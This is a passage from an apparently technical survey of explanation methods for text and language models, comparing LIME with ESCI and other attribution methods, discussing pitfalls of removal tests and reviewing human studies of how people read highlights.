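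The second part is an interpreter network that picks out the prompt sentences behind a target sentence in the response. It gives each prompt sentence a weight *m*<sub>*i*</sub> between 0 and 1, and its training minimises

*E*(selected sentences, target) − *E*(remaining sentences, target) + λ Σ *m*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *E* is the energy and λ is the price of selecting a sentence. The first term favours selections that fit the target, and the second penalises leaving relevant sentences behind. Because the user names the target sentence, one fact does not get lost in the average over a long response.

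ESCI needs about 20,000 model runs for training and none afterwards. The researchers calculate that it needs fewer runs in total than LIME after 20 prompts, but they allow LIME 1,000 runs per prompt. Their prompts have about 15 sentences, so a method like C-LIME, at ten runs per sentence, would need 150 runs per prompt, and ESCI would need fewer in total only after 133 prompts. Compared with leave-one-out, which needs 16 runs per prompt, ESCI would need fewer only after 1,250 prompts.

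This saving makes ESCI's explanations less faithful. Once trained, ESCI never runs the language model on the prompt it explains, so it selects the prompt sentences that usually go with such a response. If the model ignored a relevant sentence this time, ESCI would probably select it anyway.

The study tests highlights by asking a model to write biographies from lists of facts. The model writes a new biography from only some of the facts, and a separate network estimates whether it still entails the target sentence. Sufficiency measures this when the model sees only the selected facts and should be high, while comprehensiveness measures it when the model sees only the other facts and should be low. These directions are the reverse of those in the earlier definitions, which measure how far confidence falls. The gap is sufficiency minus comprehensiveness. In the table, LIME needs only the model's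 text, and "word matching" is a program that selects the facts whose wording resembles the target sentence.

| Method | Sufficiency, Llama-3.1-8B | Comprehensiveness, Llama-3.1-8B | Gap, Llama-3.1-8B | Gap, Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| ESCI | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| The model's own choice | 0.523 | 0.457 | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Word matching | 0.602 | 0.542 | 0.060 | 0.180 |
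| Random | 0.408 | 0.652 | −0.244 | −0.283 |

LIME had a larger gap than ESCI on both models. A version of LIME that uses Llama's probabilities reached 0.149. ESCI had a larger gap than Llama's explanations of itself but not Gemma's, which had the largest gap of any method tested on that model. The researchers nevertheless write that ESCI exceeds the models' explanations of themselves.

ESCI fell further behind with other measures of survival. With sentence similarity on Llama, its gap was 0.023, compared with 0.301 for LIME and 0.240 for word matching. With log-probability, word matching scored highest, at 0.725. Word matching never uses the language model, so a high score on this task may only mean that a method finds facts worded like the output.

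The gap also favors methods that select more text. Selecting every fact would leave the full prompt in the first test and an empty one in the second, which should make the gap nearly as large as possible. The study keeps every sentence with a positive score instead of a fixed number of sentences, so part of the difference in gap between methods may come from how much they select.

### When hiding text changes nothing

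The target sentences in that experiment still had surprisingly high scores without the selected facts, about 0.5 on Llama. The researchers attribute this to the models' stored knowledge, since a model may be able to state a person's profession even when it is not in the prompt. The measure could also be responsible, because it ignores the verdict "neutral" and compares only entailment with contradiction. A biography that does not mention the profession can therefore still get a middling score.

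In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) see stored knowledge as a reason to distrust removal tests for language models in general. A model may ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training, and then hiding the highlighted words changes nothing. They cite models that still predict a sentiment after researchers removed every word that expresses one.

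Their other objection is that an altered prompt may make the model refuse to answer. Suppose hiding an unimportant phrase makes a question look odd, and the model refuses. The similarity to the original answer drops from 1.0 to 0.05, so the phrase scores 0.95, probably the highest score in the prompt. An analyst can catch this by reading the new answers, but not from the scores alone.

Small changes are also a problem, because removing a comma can alter an answer. Some models even give different answers to identical prompts, and an analyst can estimate this variation by running the original prompt several times. If those answers have an average similarity of 0.9 to one another, then a similarity of 0.9 between the original answer and the one given after hiding a sentence is no evidence that the sentence mattered.

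Herrewijnen and colleagues also give a reply to the objection about stored knowledge. On this view, if an explanation attributes an answer to certain words and the answer stays the same without them, the explanation has failed to identify what the answer depended on, so the test works as it should.

The reply is right if the highlight is meant to show which words the model needed, but too strong if it is only meant to show which words the model used. A model that reads "Paris is the capital of France" may take its answer from that sentence and still answer "Paris" without it. Replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" in the sentence helps show which source the model used. If the model then answers "Lyon", it was following the context, and if it still answers "Paris", it was probably relying on memory. It also helps to run the model with no context. If it still answers "Paris", no highlight can pass a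 removal test on this question, so failing the test does not distinguish a bad highlight from a good one.

Besides stored knowledge, a bias towards particular labels can keep a model's answer unchanged. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, asked language models to compare pairs of sentences from e-SNLI and to check claims from FEVER. Masking the entire input changed fewer than 2% of the labels from Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, which the researchers attribute to this bias. On e-SNLI, for example, Llama-2 answered "entailment" more than 80% of the time, regardless of the sentences' content.

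Partial masking could have a larger effect than masking everything. On FEVER, masking a few random words changed 12.2% of Mistral's labels, while masking every word changed 1.7%. The partly masked texts probably disturbed the model in some way other than by removing information, since masking every word removes more.

### Highlights chosen by the model itself

A user can also skip the perturbations and ask the model which words it relied on. This takes one extra run, but Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the model produces this explanation like any other text, without access to the process behind its first answer. The words it names therefore need the same tests as any other highlighted words.

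Monteiro Paes and colleagues numbered the units of news articles and asked two models to list those that had mattered most for their summaries. On CNN/DM, with log-probability as the measure, the area under the removal curve was 7.1 for Granite-3.3-8B's list and 17.3 for C-LIME. With a text-only measure, the areas were 8.9 and 11.9. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3, they were 13.5 for the model's list, 14.1 for C-LIME and 13.5 for leave-one-out. The models were given units that MExGen had already split, and the splits may have hinted at the important passages, but MExGen had the advantage that the test matched its scores.

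Other comparisons use attribution methods that work with the model's internals, so their results apply only indirectly to LIME. Fayyaz and colleagues tested attention weights and two gradient methods. They first trained the models further on each task because of the label bias. The table shows how often, in per cent, masking the highlighted words changed the label on e-SNLI after this training. Each highlight was limited to the number of words people had marked in the same text.

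| Model | Chosen by the model | Best attribution method | Random words | Marked by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 16.3 | 50.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 33.0 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.3 | 46.0 | 28.3 | 51.0 |

Two of the three models chose words that mattered less than random ones. One reason may be that models sometimes listed too few words, or words that did not occur in the text, so there were fewer words to mask. The best attribution method also did better on FEVER and on a set of medical biographies, though by smaller margins. Picking the best of three methods after seeing the results favours attribution somewhat.

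Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, found no such difference. They asked four models to classify film reviews and news articles about forced labour, then to list the words that supported the answer. They also selected words by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network to the input tokens, keeping as many top tokens as people had marked. Masking either selection lowered the probability of the answer by similar amounts, and which one lowered it more depended on the model and task. The models' own choices agreed much better than the propagation method's with the words people had marked.

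The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Brandl and Eberle did not train the models further, asked for explanations only when the answer was correct, and measured probabilities instead of changed labels. They also used a different attribution method.

They also noticed that the tokens with the highest attribution scores were usually in the task instruction, such as the question or the definition of a class, not in the text to classify. Such scores can be faithful, because the model cannot answer a question that is missing from its input. But the question is the same for every review, so highlighting it does not explain why the model labeled one review positive and another negative. MExGen avoids such highlights by excluding the system prompt and any question from scoring, so it cannot show when an instruction determined the answer. If a system prompt includes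 an instruction to praise a certain product and the summary does so, MExGen can highlight only sentences from the article.

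## What readers take from a highlight

Someone who sees highlights only in the article will probably conclude that the system prompt had no effect on the summary, even if the analyst never scored the prompt. People are used to reading text that another person has marked for a purpose. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2021) argues that they read a model's highlights the same way, assuming that someone chose the highlighted text as evidence for a decision, and that they supply the reason for the choice themselves.

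### The reason a reader supplies

Jacovi and Goldberg borrow a distinction from social science between two parts of explaining behaviour. Causal attribution identifies the events that led to an action, and social attribution adds the beliefs and goals behind it. People also do both when they explain what a model does. If a translation program always gives "doctor" a masculine form, users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit beliefs.

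Readers may take a highlight as a summary or as evidence. If they take it as a summary, they expect it to contain everything the decision was based on. If they take it as evidence, they expect the highlighted words to support a decision already made and to be enough for it, but they accept that other words may also have mattered.

Readers can supply the wrong reason for a highlight even when the highlighted words did matter. Wagner and Foster (2023), in *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, studied a BERT classifier that judges one aspect of a review at a time. One review reads "I love where it is located but the service leaves much to be desired". LIME's highlights tended to include words like "service", which people had not marked as expressing an opinion. Wagner and Foster suggest that the classifier uses such words to find the opinion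 about the right subject. But the highlight is also compatible with another reason, so a reader who sees "service" highlighted for a negative verdict might think that the classifier treats the word itself as criticism.

Jacovi and Goldberg's main examples come from a different kind of system, in which one component selects words and a second receives only those words. Suppose the first component classifies a film review as negative because it mentions Iran, then passes on only the word "disappointed". The second component bases its verdict on "disappointed", but a reader wouldn't learn that "Iran" played a role. The pattern of selection can also carry information. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier using only the positions of the words a system had highlighted. On film reviews, it matched one system's decisions 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They acknowledge that this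 doesn't prove the second component used the pattern.

LIME avoids this problem because the model has already made its prediction from the full text. But top-*k* selection still does not ensure most of what readers may assume. The first four assumptions in the table come from Jacovi and Goldberg's list, and the last is added here.

| What a reader may assume | Does top-*k* selection ensure it? |
| --- | --- |
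| The words support the decision | No, ranking by absolute value can select words that count against it |
| The method chose them after the decision | Yes |
| They are enough for the decision | No |
| They include all the information behind the decision | No, the list stops at *k* |
| The decision needed them | No |

### Enough or needed

A reader can take a highlighted word to mean "this word was enough" or "this word was needed". The table shows whether each reading holds for the earlier hypothetical classifiers, counting ratings above 0.5 as positive. The last row adds a classifier that rates a text 0.9 if it contains "superb" and 0.3 otherwise.

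| Text | Highlight | Rating of the highlight alone | Rating without it | Enough? | Needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| superb and moving | superb | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes | no |
| not bad overall | not | 0.3 | 0.1 | no | yes |
| not bad overall | overall | 0.5 | 0.8 | no | no |
| superb but long | superb | 0.9 | 0.3 | yes | yes |

A reader sees one coloured word in each case. Top-*k* selection shows only that the other words scored lower, so it does not justify either reading.

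This is true even for a model that simply adds up the effects of words. In the earlier 200-word review, the ten strongest words add 0.30 and the other 190 add 0.38. If the classifier rates an empty text 0.15, it rates the whole review 0.83. The ten highlighted words alone give 0.45, a negative rating, and the other 190 alone give 0.53, a positive one. The highlighted words are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a positive rating, although no other set of ten would do better on either test.

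Jacovi and Goldberg propose the predict-select-verify procedure. The model predicts from the full text, a selector picks words, and the procedure accepts them only if the model makes the same prediction from those words alone. An analyst can add this check to LIME with one more model run. The check tests only whether the selected words are enough to produce the prediction, so it would reject "not" for "not bad overall" but accept "superb" for "superb and moving".

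A highlight that passes may still be unhelpful. In another of their examples, only "nice" is highlighted in a long review of a book holder. That word easily supports a positive verdict, but a customer can't learn from it whether the holder's sturdiness mattered.

The explanation a reader wants also depends on the alternative they have in mind. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank, but not why he chose water over tea. Similarly, LIME's picture for "electric guitar" shows which regions support that label, but not which favour it over "acoustic guitar". Suppose the guitar's body scores 0.20 for "electric guitar" and 0.18 for "acoustic guitar", while the fretboard scores 0.10 and 0.02. The body ranks first for "electric guitar", but the fretboard does more to favour "electric" over "acoustic", because its scores differ by 0.08 and the body's by only 0.02. An analyst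 can make this comparison by subtracting one class's scores from the other's if LIME fits all the superpixels on the same masks for both classes.

### LIME's own studies with people

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations help people recognise a bad classifier. In their best-known test, they trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

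"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, reports a study of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The students saw ten predictions from a classifier that labelled photographs "wolf" or "husky". Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a husky in snow, labelled "wolf", and a wolf without snow, labelled "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

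| | Before the explanations | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 is large, but the study had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look. The study also had no reliable classifier for comparison, so the fall in trust could mean that the students became better judges or just more suspicious.

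A second study did ask people to choose between a better and a worse model. In each condition, 100 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts, compared the original newsgroup classifier with the retrained version. They saw six words from each classifier's explanation for each of six documents. Most correctly chose the retrained version, which does better on the separate web pages. More people chose correctly with LIME's explanations than with those from the greedy procedure, which removes one word at a time.

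Ribeiro and colleagues also found that participants chose the better classifier much more often when they saw documents selected by a method called submodular pick rather than at random. The method repeatedly adds the document whose explanation covers the most important words not yet shown. If two posts both have "Posting" and "Host" highlighted, it would show one of them and then pick a post with different highlighted words.

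In a third study, participants improved the worse classifier by marking words to delete. Each saw ten documents with ten words highlighted in each. The researchers retrained the classifier without the marked words and showed the new explanations to other participants, for three rounds. Each round took a participant 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy rose on the web pages, which the participants had never seen. This improvement is stronger evidence of usefulness than a change in stated trust, because the researchers measured the retrained classifiers on new data.

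All three studies used models that the researchers knew were faulty or had deliberately made so. The faults also lay in a few visible words or image regions, and anyone could see that snow or "Posting" was a poor reason for the prediction. A fault that looks sensible would be harder to find. If a classifier relied on "church" only because one frequent poster used the word, readers would probably approve of the highlight.

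### Can readers predict the model?

A more demanding test is whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two versions of this test with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for those new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and the model's prediction for it, then predicted the output for an edited version, first without an explanation and then with one.

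The researchers included equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions for each class, so students could not succeed just by guessing the true label. Each LIME explanation listed five features with their weights, the surrogate's intercept and the predicted output. The table combines both tests.

| Data | Accuracy without explanations | Change with LIME, in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
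| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 | −8.6 to +10.6 |
| Personal records, predicting income | 70.7% | +11.3 | +2.4 to +20.1 |

The interval for film reviews is too wide to rule out a useful benefit or some harm. The improvement on income records is statistically significant (*p* = 0.014), but it is one of ten comparisons, because Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on two datasets. If no method had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one result this strong would still appear about 13% of the time.

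One film review shows how a list of five words can fail to predict the effect of an edit. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. LIME's intercept was 0.91 and all five words had weights smaller than 0.04, so the surrogate's rating would still be 0.91 with all five removed. Replacing "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" made the model's prediction negative. All three original words were on LIME's list, but their small weights did not indicate that this edit would change the prediction. LIME had estimated the effect of removing "human", but the students needed to know the effect of replacing it with "devoid".

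Students couldn't reliably tell which explanations would help them. They rated LIME 4.8 out of 7 on film reviews, the highest of the five methods, although it barely changed their accuracy. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more correct predictions, though they could not rule out a modest link from their data.

Researchers have since extended these tests to generated text and used language models in place of human readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model may be able to predict the output from the input alone, in which case its success is no evidence that the explanation was informative. The paper also reports that Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) ran counterfactual tests on generated text and found that explanations helped more on tasks that require a skill than on tasks that require knowledge.

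### Six reasons for a fraud score

People who use a model at work usually have to make their own decision rather than predict the model's. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations on this kind of task with three professional fraud analysts who reviewed online payments. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's fraud score, and finally both with an explanation. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest absolute scores, in red if they raised the fraud score and green if they lowered it.

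The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the data alone, 51.0% with the data and the fraud score, and 58.6% with the data, the score and LIME. The improvement from adding LIME was not statistically significant. Half of the transactions were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

LIME's lists also varied little. They used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in 89.7% of the lists. Jesus and colleagues think this is probably why the analysts liked LIME least. A feature that is almost always on the list does little to distinguish one transaction from another, although its sign and value may still differ.

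Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They kept the true fraud rate of 15%, let analysts refer difficult cases to a senior colleague, and measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions. They also tested two kinds of fake explanation, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

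| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Seconds per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and fraud score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 |
| The same with LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 |
| The same with random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 |
| The same with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 |

LIME did not significantly change lost revenue or accuracy compared with the fraud score alone. Accuracy is a poor guide here, since approving every transaction would have been 85% accurate.

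The analysts were nevertheless sure of more of their decisions with LIME (36%) than with the score alone (24%), though they referred about as many cases to a senior colleague. Their confidence fell again with the fake explanations, which came last, so practice alone probably does not explain the rise. They noticed that the fake explanations were worse, but made equally good decisions with them.

Both studies had only three analysts, who saw the conditions in a fixed order, so the results cannot rule out small benefits. Neither study tested faithfulness, and a list can describe the model accurately but still be useless to an expert who already knows what to look for in a transaction.

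### How people read the colours

Even when a highlight shows the scores directly, readers do not always see them as intended. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, 2022) showed 50 people 150 sentences from reviews, with each word in a shade of red. Participants rated one word in each sentence from 1 to 7 for how important they thought it was to the model. The researchers had assigned the shades at random, so any consistent effect of a word's length or meaning had to come from the readers.

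The shade had by far the largest effect, but longer words also seemed more important to participants, up to about eight letters, possibly because they have a larger coloured area. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings too, probably because participants mixed in their own view of what should matter. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important.

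Schuff and colleagues ran a second study in German with 25 participants and a third in English with scores from Integrated Gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, but a word's position in the sentence had a significant effect only in the German one. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the word-length effect again on Wikipedia texts, with both random scores and SHAP values. It also found that the surrounding words influence how people read a score.

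These studies used graded colours and did not test highlights with a single colour, in which length and meaning may have even more influence.

### What to show with a highlight

Graded colour lets a reader see whether one word dominates, but readers judge shades relative to one another, and some treat a very light shade as no colour. Bars with a fixed scale give them a reference point. In the third study by Schuff and colleagues, bars removed the effect of word length on readers' ratings but not most of the other effects. The researchers also corrected the shades for the expected bias, which stopped ratings from changing over the session but distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

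Other additions give readers different information. The earlier additive classifier starts at 0.5, adds 0.2 for "brilliant" and 0.1 for "warm", and subtracts 0.25 for "overlong", so it rates a review with all three words 0.55. The table compares two possible two-word highlights of that review.

| Information shown with the highlight | brilliant, overlong | brilliant, warm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign | one for, one against | both for |
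| Share of the total absolute score | 82% | 55% |
| Fit of the full surrogate | perfect | perfect |
| Model's rating of the highlight alone | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Model's rating without the highlight | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Different colours for positive and negative scores show, with no extra effort, that "overlong" counts against the verdict. The highlighted words' share of the score shows how much the selection left out, but a larger share does not make a highlight a better reason for the verdict. "Brilliant" and "overlong" have the larger share, yet the classifier rates the pair negative on its own.

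The surrogate's fit is the same for both highlights because it measures how well all the scores together reproduce the model's outputs. A poor fit can show that the scores are unreliable, but the fit doesn't show whether the selected words are enough to produce the model's rating. Readers need the model's rating of the highlighted words alone to check that, and its rating of the text without them to check whether they were needed. Each rating takes one extra model run and depends on the replacement rule, so the display should state the rule alongside the ratings.
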